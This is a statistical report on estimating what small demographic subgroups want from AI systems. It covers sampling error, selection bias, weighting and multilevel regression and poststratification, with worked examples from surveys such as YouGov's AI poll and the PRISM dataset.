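# Estimating subgroup preferences about AI behaviour from few survey respondents

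## What is being estimated, and why a small sample is not enough

AI companies, pollsters and academics run surveys to find out how people want AI systems to behave, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse or how blunt its advice should be. These surveys usually reach one or two thousand people, which is plenty for a national average but leaves many subgroups with a few dozen respondents, or none. A subgroup is a part of the population that shares one or more characteristics, such as women over 65 in one country. Working out what such a subgroup thinks is a problem in small area estimation, a branch of survey statistics that started with counties and districts and now covers any subgroup with too few respondents to estimate its views well from their answers alone.

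In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April 2026 poll of American adults, 27% said publicly available AI tools should be allowed to give personalised legal advice, 45% said they should not and 26% did not know. YouGov interviewed 1,082 people but asked each of them a random 10 of 15 such questions, so 711 people got this one. They included 77 Black respondents, but the published table has an asterisk instead of percentages for that group, so it gives no estimate of what Black Americans think about the question. The cut-off for publishing percentages is probably 100 respondents, since the same tables give them for a group of 101 but not for a group of 96.

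OpenAI collected input from over 1,000 people worldwide and used it to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A group that makes up 2% of a pool that size has about 20 members.

"What the group thinks" can mean three different quantities, and they call for different data.

The simplest quantity to estimate is the group's average answer, such as the share of its members who would let a chatbot give legal advice. The obvious method is to average the answers of only those respondents who belong to the group, which is called the direct estimate. But anything else that predicts the share will also help estimate it.

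A researcher also needs to estimate the spread of answers within the group. For a yes/no question, the average determines the spread. On a five-point scale it does not, because a group averages 3 if everyone picks 3, but also if half pick 1 and half pick 5. A single default setting would suit everyone in the first case and nobody in the second. To measure spread, a researcher needs individual answers from the group itself, and enough of them to include people with minority views. If 5% of a group hold some view, a random sample of 30 has about a one in five chance of including none of them.

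The last quantity is the difference between two groups' averages. Errors in both averages affect it, so estimating it takes more respondents than estimating either average alone, and both groups must answer the same wording at about the same time. However, the difference is still right if both averages are off by the same amount, for example because survey panel members in both groups are five points more permissive than other people in their group.

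### Sampling error

Suppose a researcher could draw people from the group purely at random. Chance alone would still push the sample's average away from the group's. For a yes/no question where a share *p* of the group would answer yes, a single answer has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent answers divides that by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

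About 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, and that distance is the margin of error. It is widest at *p* = 0.5, which pollsters conventionally assume. The margin for the difference between two groups of equal size is √2 times as wide because the two variances add.

| Respondents in the group | Margin for its average | Margin for the difference between two such groups |
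|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | ±44 points |
| 30 | ±18 points | ±25 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 385 | ±5 points | ±7 points |
| 1,500 | ±2.5 points | ±3.6 points |

A survey of 1,500 people includes about 30 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, so the margin of error is 2.5 points for the nation but 18 points for the group. Reducing the group's margin to 5 points takes about 385 of its members, which means surveying more than 19,000 people. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires four times as many respondents.

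The standard error formula starts to fail when samples are very small. With ten respondents, the share who say yes can only change in steps of ten percentage points. If none of the ten says yes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, implying certainty, even though a sample of ten from a subgroup in which 26% would say yes contains no yes answers about one time in twenty.

How much this matters depends on the size of the true differences between groups. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of the qualities people ask for in AI systems, reports that respondents with a graduate or professional degree were more likely to request truthfulness (a coefficient of 0.107) and less likely to request politeness (−0.112). If those coefficients are differences in probability, the gaps are about 11 points, less than half the margin of error for two groups of 30. Reducing the margin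 to 11 points takes about 160 people in each group, and even then, if the true gap were 11 points, the observed gap would exceed the margin only half the time.

The legal-advice question shows the same thing with real counts. In YouGov's poll, 33% of men and 22% of women would allow it, a gap of 11 points. With 314 men and 397 women, the margin of error on that gap is under 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap between Hispanic and White respondents is almost as large, 37% against 27%, but only 105 respondents were Hispanic, so the margin is about 10 points and the gap could easily be due to chance.

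### Selection bias

All of this assumes random sampling. Real respondents choose to take part, and if that choice is related to their opinions, the sample is biased in a way that the margin of error does not cover. Suppose 40% of a group would allow AI legal advice, and that these people are one and a half times as likely as the others to join a survey panel. Half of the group's panel members will then be in favour. With 100 respondents, the researcher reports 50%, give or take 10 points. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, but the estimate is still 10 points too high.

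The statistician Xiao-Li Meng put this into an exact identity, which Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, take as their starting point:

error of the sample average = *ρ* × √( (1 − *f*) / *f* ) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that is in the sample, *σ* is the standard deviation of answers in the population, and *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. Random selection keeps *ρ* on the order of one over the square root of the population size, or about 0.00006 for 300 million people. Self-selection does not guarantee this. Kawano and colleagues find that a sample of 3 million out of 300 million with a *ρ* of only 0.005 is about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Researchers cannot calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because it also depends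 on the answers of people outside the sample.

YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so it is exposed to this problem. Random recruitment reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which is more about the use and effects of AI than about how it should behave, used a panel of randomly selected adults. Its cumulative response rate, which accounts for everyone who declined or dropped out along the way, was still only 3%. People who regularly fill in web surveys are probably more at ease with software than people who don't, which could bias results on questions about chatbots.

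### What weighting does, and where it stops

The standard remedy is weighting. If women are half of the population but 40% of the sample, each woman counts for 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 respondents and each man for 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. Pollsters do this for many characteristics together, often by raking, in which they adjust the weights to match the population's age distribution, then its education distribution and so on, and repeat the cycle until all the distributions match. YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education, region, past voting and several other traits. Weighting removes selection bias to the extent that respondents resemble non-respondents with the same traits. If panel members are keener on AI than other people of the same age, education and past vote, the bias remains.

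Weighting also reduces precision. YouGov's weights run from 0.052 to 6.076, so one respondent can count for more than a hundred times as much as another. The statistician Leslie Kish's rule of thumb is that weighting multiplies the variance by 1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation, when their mean is one. YouGov's standard deviation is 0.848, which multiplies the variance by 1.72, so its 1,082 respondents give about as much precision as 630 equally weighted ones. This correction raises the full poll's margin of error from 3.0 points to 3.9, the figure YouGov states, and the margin for the Hispanic–White gap above from 10 points to 13.

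A larger group can even have a wider margin of error than a smaller one. Pew Research Center interviewed extra Asian adults to get a better estimate for them, but its margin of error was 5.6 points for the 554 Asian respondents and 4.9 points for the 505 Black respondents. The most likely reason is that survey weights varied more among the Asian respondents.

Weighting does very little for a group with hardly any respondents. Suppose a survey of 1,500 should contain 30 members of a group but contains 15. Doubling their weights restores the group's proper share of the national figure but leaves the group's own average unchanged, because the sum of the answers and the count that divides it both double. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, confirmed on a Korean survey of media use that raking by sex and age leaves the estimate for each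 sex-by-age group identical to the direct one. Adding education to the raking does change the estimates, but in the smallest samples sometimes no set of weights fitted all the population figures. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) points out that the weights are themselves estimated from few people, which adds further noise to the direct estimate.

A small sample can also leave a group with no respondents. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which also uses Korean media data, 24% of random draws of about 86 people left at least one sex-by-age group empty. Weighting cannot produce an estimate for an empty group, so the estimate has to rely entirely on information from outside that group.

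### Trading variance for bias

A researcher can accept a little bias in exchange for much less variance. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias.

In the earlier example of 30 people in a survey of 1,500, if sampling is random and opinion is split near the middle, the group's direct estimate has no bias and a standard error of 9.1 points. The average of the other 1,470 respondents has a standard error of only 1.3 points, but as an estimate for the group it is biased by however much the group differs from everyone else. If that difference is less than 9 points, everyone else's answers are, on average, a better guide to the group's opinion than its own 30 answers. Combining the two estimates can do better than either. If the true difference is exactly 9 points, each estimate has a typical error of about 9.1 points, while their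 simple average has a typical error of about 6.4.

This is the core of what small area statisticians call borrowing strength. Partial pooling does it systematically, using a model of all groups to determine how far to pull each group's estimate, with a stronger pull for groups with fewer respondents. *A Two-Stage Bayesian Small Area Estimation Approach for Proportions* (2023) argues for model-based estimates because, although they may be biased, their reduced variance gives them a lower mean squared error.

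Pooling biases the estimates for some groups more than others. A group close to the average gets a more precise estimate with little bias, but the estimate for a group that thinks differently is pulled towards everyone else's views. Researchers often single out a group because they suspect that it thinks differently. Estimating the bias and subtracting it raises the variance again. *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020) explains that a single regression for all areas has a variance that shrinks as the total sample grows, at the risk of large bias, whereas correcting each area's bias using its own respondents makes the variance depend on the size of that area's sample.

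Besides other groups' answers, an estimate can draw on auxiliary data, meaning information from outside the survey that helps to predict a group's answers, such as an earlier survey, past voting, or the average age or unemployment rate of a district. Good auxiliary data can reduce noise without adding much bias. *Small area estimation using incomplete auxiliary information* (2026) describes how calibrating a direct estimate against known population figures reduces its variance and keeps it approximately unbiased, provided that the group has some respondents. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), the most common way to estimate opinion in small political units, uses both other groups' answers and auxiliary data. It predicts the answer for every demographic combination with a partially pooled model, then averages the predictions, weighting each by its share of the population.

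Useful auxiliary data are not always available. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, notes that censuses rarely record the strongest predictors of public opinion, such as party identification. Party seems to matter for preferences about AI behaviour, at least on the legal-advice question, where 38% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats in YouGov's poll would allow it. How much a person already uses chatbots may matter more, and censuses are unlikely to record that either.

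Some researchers now use language models to fill in the missing information. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, so it can answer questions in ordinary language. A researcher can describe a person to it (a retired nurse of 70 in a small town, for example), add a survey question, and record the reply as a simulated respondent's answer. Researchers can cheaply collect tens of thousands of these replies, which nearly eliminates sampling error but does not reduce any bias in the model.

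## Surveys of how people want AI to behave, and how few respondents each group has

Several studies of what different groups want from chatbots draw on one dataset, PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants first filled in a questionnaire, in which they used sliders to rate how important it is that a model is factual, creative, in line with their values and so on, and wrote instructions for an imagined AI in their own words. Most then held about six conversations each with a selection of 21 language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100.

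For the UK and the US, the researchers set quotas of at least 300 people each, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. That leaves at most about 900 people for the other 36 countries of residence, or 25 per country on average. Groups by country of birth are even smaller on average. The 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, so at least 26 of those countries had fewer than 30 participants each. The real number must be much higher, because the UK and the US account for so much of the total.

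Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by the ratings of people from each region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia. Some of these shifts may be chance. Most regions outside the UK and the US probably have between 100 and 200 participants, and Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people drawn at random from all participants often produce different orders for the top ten models. Groups also tended to raise different topics, so a difference in ratings can come from what people asked about.

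Still, it matters whose ratings are used. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 Americans choose a single model for everyone. When all 100 were White, the average rating across the population was no worse than with a representative group of 100, but non-White participants were worse off.

### What PRISM's participants asked for

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale sorted the 1,500 written instructions into categories. Truthfulness was the most common request, with 49% asking for it. Fewer than a quarter asked for any other value, including friendliness or care (23%, in a category called "Helpful, Friendship & Love"), politeness (22%) and prudence, such as admitting uncertainty (18%). Participants disagreed on some values. For example, 131 wanted AI to seem human, 76 wanted it not to, and 22 had mixed feelings.

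These figures count what people thought to mention, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it. The same people rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness on PRISM's sliders, and the average ratings were between 86 and 89 out of 100.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then estimated how much the share asking for each value differs between groups, holding other characteristics constant. They fitted a linear regression to yes/no outcomes, so a coefficient of 0.1 means a difference of ten percentage points. These are some of their results, including the two for education that appeared in the previous section:

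| Group | Value | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Helpful, Friendship & Love | −0.125 | 0.024 |
| Men | Politeness | −0.056 | 0.024 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Truthfulness | 0.107 | 0.040 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Prudence | 0.119 | 0.031 |
| Graduate or professional degree | Politeness | −0.112 | 0.033 |
| Latin America | Truthfulness | −0.133 | 0.051 |
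| Germanic Europe | Prudence | 0.214 | 0.055 |
| Nordic countries | Customisation | 0.192 | 0.052 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Customisation | 0.087 | 0.042 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Diversity of viewpoints | −0.080 | 0.034 |

The standard errors for most regions are about twice those for gender, because each region has far fewer respondents than each gender. The Latin American gap of 13 points has a margin of error of 10 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 23 points.

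Statistically significant gaps between small groups also tend to be overestimates. With a standard error of 5 points, an estimate is significant only if it exceeds about 10 points. If the true gap were 5 points, the estimate would usually not be significant, and whenever it was, it would be at least about twice the true gap. So the regional gaps that researchers highlight are probably exaggerated. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also used the same data to decide which groups to keep separate and to estimate the gaps between them, which makes the standard errors too small. They call this analysis exploratory and say that it should be used to generate hypotheses, not test them.

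The categories are uncertain. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with the first coder about equally well (0.51 on the full dataset). The two people seem to have interpreted some categories differently but consistently, notably "Helpful, Friendship & Love" and customisation. The largest gender gap and the Nordic result come from these categories, so another coder might have found a different gender gap in the same answers.

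### Larger samples and more languages

OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec had about as many respondents as PRISM. Some other surveys are much larger or cover fewer countries in more depth.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies by a team mostly at Meta, both in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For the first, YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples, an average of 3,000 per country. Each person read 20 of 60 everyday requests in a local language and picked the best of four replies to each. Three of the replies expressed different values. For example, one might be religious and traditional, another secular, and the third a balance between them. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the middle, but substantial minorities leaned each way.

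Even this survey has few respondents from small groups. A group that makes up 2% of a country has about 60 members in a sample of 3,000. Each person saw a third of the requests, so only about 20 group members judged any given request.

For the second study, the Community Alignment dataset, 3,603 paid annotators made 233,319 comparisons between chatbot replies, two thirds of them in languages other than English. The subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity contain 2,215 people, against 473 in PRISM's balanced UK and US samples. (A group that makes up 10% of one of those PRISM samples has about 24 members.)

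The number of comparisons makes the dataset look better suited to studying small groups than it is. Suppose *n* people from a group each make *m* comparisons. Let *B* be the variance between people's typical answers and *W* the variance of one person's answers around their own typical answer. Then:

variance of the group's average = *B* / *n* + *W* / (*n* × *m*)

The median annotator made 67 comparisons, which shrinks the second term almost to nothing but leaves the first unchanged. A group of 30 annotators may produce 2,000 comparisons, but these still come from only 30 people. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer multi-country dataset, takes 53,988 rows for India from Community Alignment, whose five countries average only about 720 annotators each.

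In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate from 1 to 7 how important four features are when they choose an AI service. Americans gave higher average scores than Germans to accuracy (6.02 against 5.14), measures against harmful content (5.65 against 5.29) and reducing bias (5.54 against 4.75). The two groups gave similar scores to portraying an aspirational view of society (4.55 against 4.43). After adjusting for other characteristics, women rated safety 0.51 points higher than men did (95% interval 0.40 to 0.62).

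A different approach is to make people trade one good thing against another. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, ran a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two options with different features. They recruited 634 people in the US, Germany and Australia through Prolific and 205 in China through another platform, Credamo, and kept 829 after exclusions. Each person made 11 choices between two AI systems for medicine, lending or education. Each system came with four of 11 ethical principles, such as privacy or fairness. Carroll and colleagues modelled the choices like this:

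probability of choosing system A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*V*ᴮ − *V*ᴬ))

*V* is the sum of the coefficients of a system's four principles. Solidarity's coefficient is set to zero, and privacy has the highest, at 0.226. If two systems are identical, replacing solidarity with privacy in one of them raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 56%. The figure is about 60% in Australia and 52% in China, and the standard errors are small enough that this gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

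| Source | People | Size of some groups |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | 1,500 | About 25 per country of residence outside the UK and US |
| Zhang and colleagues, survey | 15,000 | About 3,000 per country |
| Zhang and colleagues, Community Alignment | 3,603 | About 720 per country |
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | 3,556 | About 260 German Green supporters |
| Carroll and colleagues | 829 | 150 Australians, 17 Germans aged 50 or over |

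### Problems that no estimator repairs

The methods in the rest of this report make better use of a survey's answers, but they can't detect when those answers came from the wrong people or mean something other than they appear to.

PRISM's participants all speak English and do paid tasks online, so they represent the population poorly in countries where few people do either. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* adds that PRISM has people from only one country in Africa and two in South America, so the row for Sub-Saharan Africa in the table above describes English-speaking crowdworkers from a single country. Partial pooling would reduce the noise but not the bias, because it would draw on similar crowdworkers elsewhere. In Carroll and colleagues' comparison, the Chinese participants came from a different platform than the Americans and were nearly ten years younger on average, so platform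 or age may explain some of the difference between countries.

People can also choose only among the replies they are shown. Zhang and colleagues sampled replies to everyday requests from 21 language models and found that traditional values and economic and physical security were often missing. Depending on which of the two they looked for, 60–80% of sets of four replies contained none that expressed it. They then had a language model relabel PRISM's conversations as if a person with one fixed set of values had made every choice. Models trained on those choices barely moved towards those values. Models trained on choices among deliberately varied replies beat the originals in around 70–90% of comparisons. So two groups may appear to agree in PRISM's ratings because the replies they saw were too similar to reveal a disagreement.

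Respondents may also mean different things by the same word. When PRISM's participants explained what they meant by truthfulness, some wanted expert sources, some wanted all sides of an argument, and some wanted unpopular claims that they thought others were suppressing. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an earlier study of AI in education in which Nigerian participants took accessibility to mean good output, while German and Japanese participants took it to mean personalisation. Comparing support for "accessibility" across these countries would therefore mean comparing support for different things. Statistical tests can sometimes detect such differences in meaning, but they usually require many more than 30 people per group. Interviewing a few people about how they understood the question is often more practical.

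Response style is harder to spot. People in some cultures give high ratings more readily, so a higher score can reflect that habit rather than a stronger preference. One check is to subtract each country's average rating across all features from its rating for each feature. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, Americans averaged 5.44 over the four features and Germans 4.90. Safety is then 0.21 above average in the US and 0.39 above average in Germany, so Germans rate safety higher relative to the other features even though Americans give it a higher score. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute the higher American scores to greater familiarity with AI, which could also be right. If Americans do care more about all four features, subtracting the average removes a real difference, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is correct.

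Making people choose avoids generous scoring, but some groups may choose less consistently than others. In a choice model, people who choose less consistently get smaller coefficients, even if their priorities are the same as everyone else's. Chinese participants had smaller coefficients for most principles, so inconsistency may explain part of the gap in privacy. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because inconsistency alone would shrink every coefficient by the same proportion. The Chinese coefficient for fairness is 80% of the overall one, while the coefficient for privacy is only about a third of the overall one.

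### Answers without a stable preference behind them

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this undermines reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of reply that raters prefer. They searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

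In 44 of these inconsistent pairs, the prompt, reply and model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 reflected no preference and that 14 reflected a preference the person had made up on the spot. I would not put much weight on these proportions, because they rest on the researchers' own reading of only 44 cases.

Some of them may also have a harmless explanation. PRISM's participants rated up to four replies side by side, so the same reply could look better or worse depending on the others shown with it.

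Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency isn't purely random, so averaging over many raters won't fully remove its effect. In a second dataset, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention alone doesn't explain it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown that removing inconsistent raters produces a better model.

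The effect of unstable answers on subgroup estimates depends on what the researcher wants to know. The usual margin of error for a group's average already covers random instability, because researchers calculate it from the observed variation in answers, which instability increases. Estimates of the spread within a group are less reliable, since a group whose members answer at random can look just as divided as one split between two firmly held views. Estimates of differences between groups are probably less affected than estimates of spread. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in their second dataset, which suggests that inconsistency blurs differences between groups more often than it creates them.

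Even a stable answer may not predict what someone will choose. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between how important people said a feature was in the questionnaire and how much it affected their ratings of real conversations. A group's stated preferences can therefore differ from those inferred from its ratings.

### Differences that surveys can detect unaided

Direct estimates work well when both the groups and the difference between them are large. The raw gap between Americans and Germans on accuracy is 0.88 points, with a margin of error of 0.10. The gender gap on safety is also clear, with nearly 1,800 respondents of each gender.

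Two thousand respondents can be too few to establish even a national preference. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed at least that many people in each of seven countries about how governments should regulate AI, rather than how AI should behave. Across all seven, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. The preference was clear in six countries. The 2,036 respondents in China also favoured safety, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

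## How multilevel regression and poststratification works

The 1970 US census collected incomes from only a sample of residents, so it had very few answers for places with under 1,000 people. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot pulled each small place's sample average towards a regression's prediction. In 1979 they reported that the combined figures had a smaller average error than either the sample averages or the averages for whole counties. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Si, 2020) cites their work as a motivation for MRP.

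Gelman and Little (1997) turned the idea into MRP in *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* and applied it to US pre-election polls. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004) used the same approach on polls from 1988 and 1992 in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*. They expected it to be most useful for estimating state-level opinion on issues, rather than for forecasting elections.

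### Choosing characteristics and forming cells

The researcher starts by choosing characteristics that probably predict the answer and that appear in both the survey and a census. Each has to be a set of categories, so age becomes age bands. Crossing all the categories gives the cells, the smallest subgroups that the model distinguishes. If there are *K* characteristics and the first has *J*₁ categories, the second *J*₂ and so on:

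number of cells = *J*₁ × *J*₂ × … × *J*ᴷ

The number of cells grows quickly as variables are added. Two sexes, six age bands, five levels of education and ten regions make 600 cells, and adding five ethnic groups makes 3,000. A survey of 1,500 people would leave at least half of those 3,000 cells empty.

*Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (Gao, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) analysed a US phone survey about same-sex marriage using sex, ethnicity, education, income, state and age in single years. These variables combine into about 2.6 million possible cells. The poststratification frame, the table of how many people are in each cell, came from a large official survey and had 929,082 rows. The phone survey had 24,387 respondents, or about one for every 38 rows.

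Ordinary poststratification uses the direct estimate in each cell, so it fails if a cell is empty. MRP instead uses predictions from a model fitted to the whole sample.

### The multilevel model

For a yes/no question, a simple version of the model is:

Pr(person *i* says yes) = logit⁻¹( *β*₀ + *β*₁*xᵢ* + *a*[age of *i*] + *b*[education of *i*] + *c*[region of *i*] )

Here logit⁻¹(*v*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*v*)), which turns any number into a probability. *xᵢ* is 1 for women and 0 for men. Each age band, education level and region has its own adjustment, which statisticians call a varying intercept. The model assumes that the adjustments for each characteristic come from a normal distribution:

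*a*[each age band] ~ Normal(0, *σ*ₐ²)

and likewise for *b* and *c*, each with its own variance. This assumption produces the partial pooling. If age bands answer much alike, the estimate of *σ*ₐ is small and the model pulls all the age adjustments towards zero. If they differ a lot, *σ*ₐ is large and the model lets them stay apart.

Suppose that *β*₀ is −0.4, which on its own means 40% say yes. If the adjustments are −0.2 for women, −0.5 for people over 65 and +0.1 for one region, the total for women over 65 in that region is −1.0, which means 27% say yes. The model makes this prediction even if the survey reached none of these women.

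Regions can also have predictors of their own. Instead of centring each region's adjustment on zero, the researcher centres it on a value predicted from facts about the region:

*c*[region] ~ Normal( *γ* × *z*[region], *σ*꜀² )

In one simulation, Gao and colleagues predicted each US state's adjustment from its Democratic vote share in 2004 and its share of Evangelicals and Mormons. The model then pulls the estimate for a state with few respondents towards those for states with similar voting and religion, instead of towards the national average.

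### How strongly the model pulls

The logistic model pools on the scale inside the brackets, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with plain averages. Suppose that *n* members of a group answer a question, that individual answers within the group have variance *s*², and that a model of all groups predicts an average of *m* for this one. Groups' true averages scatter around their predictions with variance *t*². If *ȳ* is the group's direct estimate and *w* is the weight it gets, then:

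estimate = *w* × *ȳ* + (1 − *w*) × *m*

Chance in who was sampled adds *w*² × *s*²/*n* to the mean squared error. The gap between the group's true average and the model's prediction adds (1 − *w*)² × *t*². The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w* is zero, which means *w* × *s*²/*n* = (1 − *w*) × *t*². Solving for *w* gives:

*w* = *n* / ( *n* + *s*²/*t*² )

Suppose opinion on a yes/no question is fairly evenly split, so *s*² is about 0.25, and groups typically differ from their predictions by 10 percentage points, so *t*² is 0.01. A group's own answers then count as much as the model's prediction when the group has *s*²/*t*², or about 25, respondents.

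Suppose the model predicts 55% support in a group, but 8 of its 10 respondents say yes. The weight is 10/35, or 0.29, and the estimate is 0.29 × 80% + 0.71 × 55%, or 62%. If 80 out of 100 respondents said yes, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 75%. With no respondents, the weight is zero and the estimate is the model's 55%, which is how MRP handles an unobserved group.

Pooling also reduces the uncertainty. The biostatistician Patrick Breheny points out in his lecture notes that the weight on the model's prediction, which he calls the shrinkage factor, equals the variance that remains after seeing the data divided by the variance between groups. With 10 respondents, the remaining variance is 0.71 × 0.01, so the standard deviation is a little over 8 points, compared with a standard error of 16 points for the direct estimate.

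These figures treat *m*, *s*² and *t*² as known. In practice the model has to estimate them, and it can't estimate *t*² well from only a few groups.

### Averaging the cells

The last step is to combine the cells that make up a subgroup. If *Nⱼ* is the number of people in cell *j* and *θⱼ* is the model's prediction for that cell, the estimate for subgroup *S* is:

*θ*ₛ = Σ *Nⱼθⱼ* / Σ *Nⱼ*, where both sums run over the cells in *S*

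Suppose the subgroup is women over 65 in one country, and the model divides them into two cells by education. Its estimate is 62% for women without a degree and 50% for women with one. If 70% of these women in the population have no degree, the estimate for the subgroup is 0.7 × 62% + 0.3 × 50% = 58.4%. Survey panels often have too many graduates. If only 30% of the women in the sample had no degree, weighting the cells by their shares of the sample would give 53.6%, nearly 5 points too low.

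Poststratification corrects the mix of cells, which the regression doesn't do. Like ordinary weighting, it can't correct for panel members who differ from other people in the same cell.

### Finding something better to pull towards

Pooling works better when the predictions are good, because *t*² measures how far groups scatter around them. This table shows the effect for a group with 10 respondents, again with *s*² at 0.25:

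| Typical distance of groups from their predictions | Weight on the group's own answers | Standard deviation of the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.09 | 4.8 points |
| 10 points | 0.29 | 8.5 points |
| 20 points | 0.62 | 12.4 points |

Past vote predicts answers to political questions very well, but no known predictor of preferences about AI behaviour has a comparable record. A researcher could try the share of people in a region who use chatbots, answers to a similar question in an earlier survey, or even simulated respondents' answers.

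Individual demographics may not help much either. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people rated AI answers on 20 political issues. Differences by age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment were generally small and almost always indistinguishable from zero. The regression controlled for which side of the issue each person was on, so demographics may still matter by predicting people's side. If these groups really do differ little, MRP will estimate them well, because it will put nearly all of them close to the overall average. But demographics would then be of little help in estimating the preferences of a subgroup defined by something else, such as religion or heavy use of chatbots.

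Another way to improve the target is to use the order of the categories. The standard model treats age bands as interchangeable, so it pulls the oldest band towards the overall prediction, even though people aged 75 probably have more in common with people aged 70 than with the average adult. Gao and colleagues propose structured priors, which pull each category towards its neighbours. The simplest one for age is a random walk:

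*a*[band *j*] ~ Normal( *a*[band *j* − 1], *σ*ₐ² )

An autoregressive version can weaken the pull towards the neighbouring band by multiplying the previous band's adjustment by a number *ρ* between −1 and 1, which the model estimates. Suppose that the 10 respondents above belong to the oldest band and that the next band is at 70%. With the same weight of 0.29, the estimate would be 73% instead of 62%.

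Gao and colleagues tested these priors on simulated surveys with 12 age bands, 51 states (counting Washington DC) and four income groups. They simulated opinion that rose with age, peaked in middle age or dipped in middle age. They also varied the share of the sample aged over 60 from 5% to 82%, and ran each combination 200 times.

With 100 respondents, structured priors reduced bias by around 10 points for most of the over- or under-represented age bands, and with 1,000 respondents by a few points. The gains were less reliable in some runs with 100 respondents and hardly any older people, because even the neighbouring bands had almost no data. With three or six age bands instead of 12, the structured priors made no significant difference.

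These simulations suit the method because opinion in them changes smoothly with age. In a separate test with 52 areas of Massachusetts, a prior that pulls each area towards its neighbours reduced bias when opinion had a geographical pattern, and gave nearly the same results as the standard model when it had none. All this evidence comes from simulated opinions or the same-sex marriage survey. Preferences about AI may well change smoothly with age too, but most AI surveys report only a few age bands, and a structured prior may make little difference with so few.

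In most of the simulations, the choice of prior barely changed the estimate for the whole population, even when it changed the estimates for age groups a lot. A model that gets the national figure right can therefore still be poor for subgroups. *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow* (2022) also stresses that national and small-group estimates are separate goals of MRP.

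### Characteristics missing from the frame

Surveys about AI often measure things that probably predict preferences better than age or sex. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked how often people use AI at work and in their spare time. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* considered familiarity with language models and frequency of use as predictors. A researcher can easily add these to the regression, but then needs to know how many frequent users are in each cell for the averaging step. Censuses don't count frequent AI users, and the US census doesn't ask about religion either.

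Statistical agencies may publish the total for each trait but not the full cross-table, often to protect privacy. Suppose 30% of a group is over 65 and 20% uses chatbots every day. If the two traits were independent, multiplying the totals would give the share of older daily users, 6%. But the totals alone are compatible with any share from 0% to 20%. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which uses language models to estimate how opinion is distributed within countries, multiplies separate totals in this way and acknowledges that the result does not recover the exact size of overlapping groups.

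Marbach describes two ways to use more information. One is to rake a survey's cross-table until it matches the census totals. The other is to use the survey to predict the missing characteristic from those the census records. Both assume that characteristics are related in the population as they are in the survey, and usually that the relationship is the same everywhere. Researchers also tend to ignore the uncertainty these methods add, so their intervals are too narrow.

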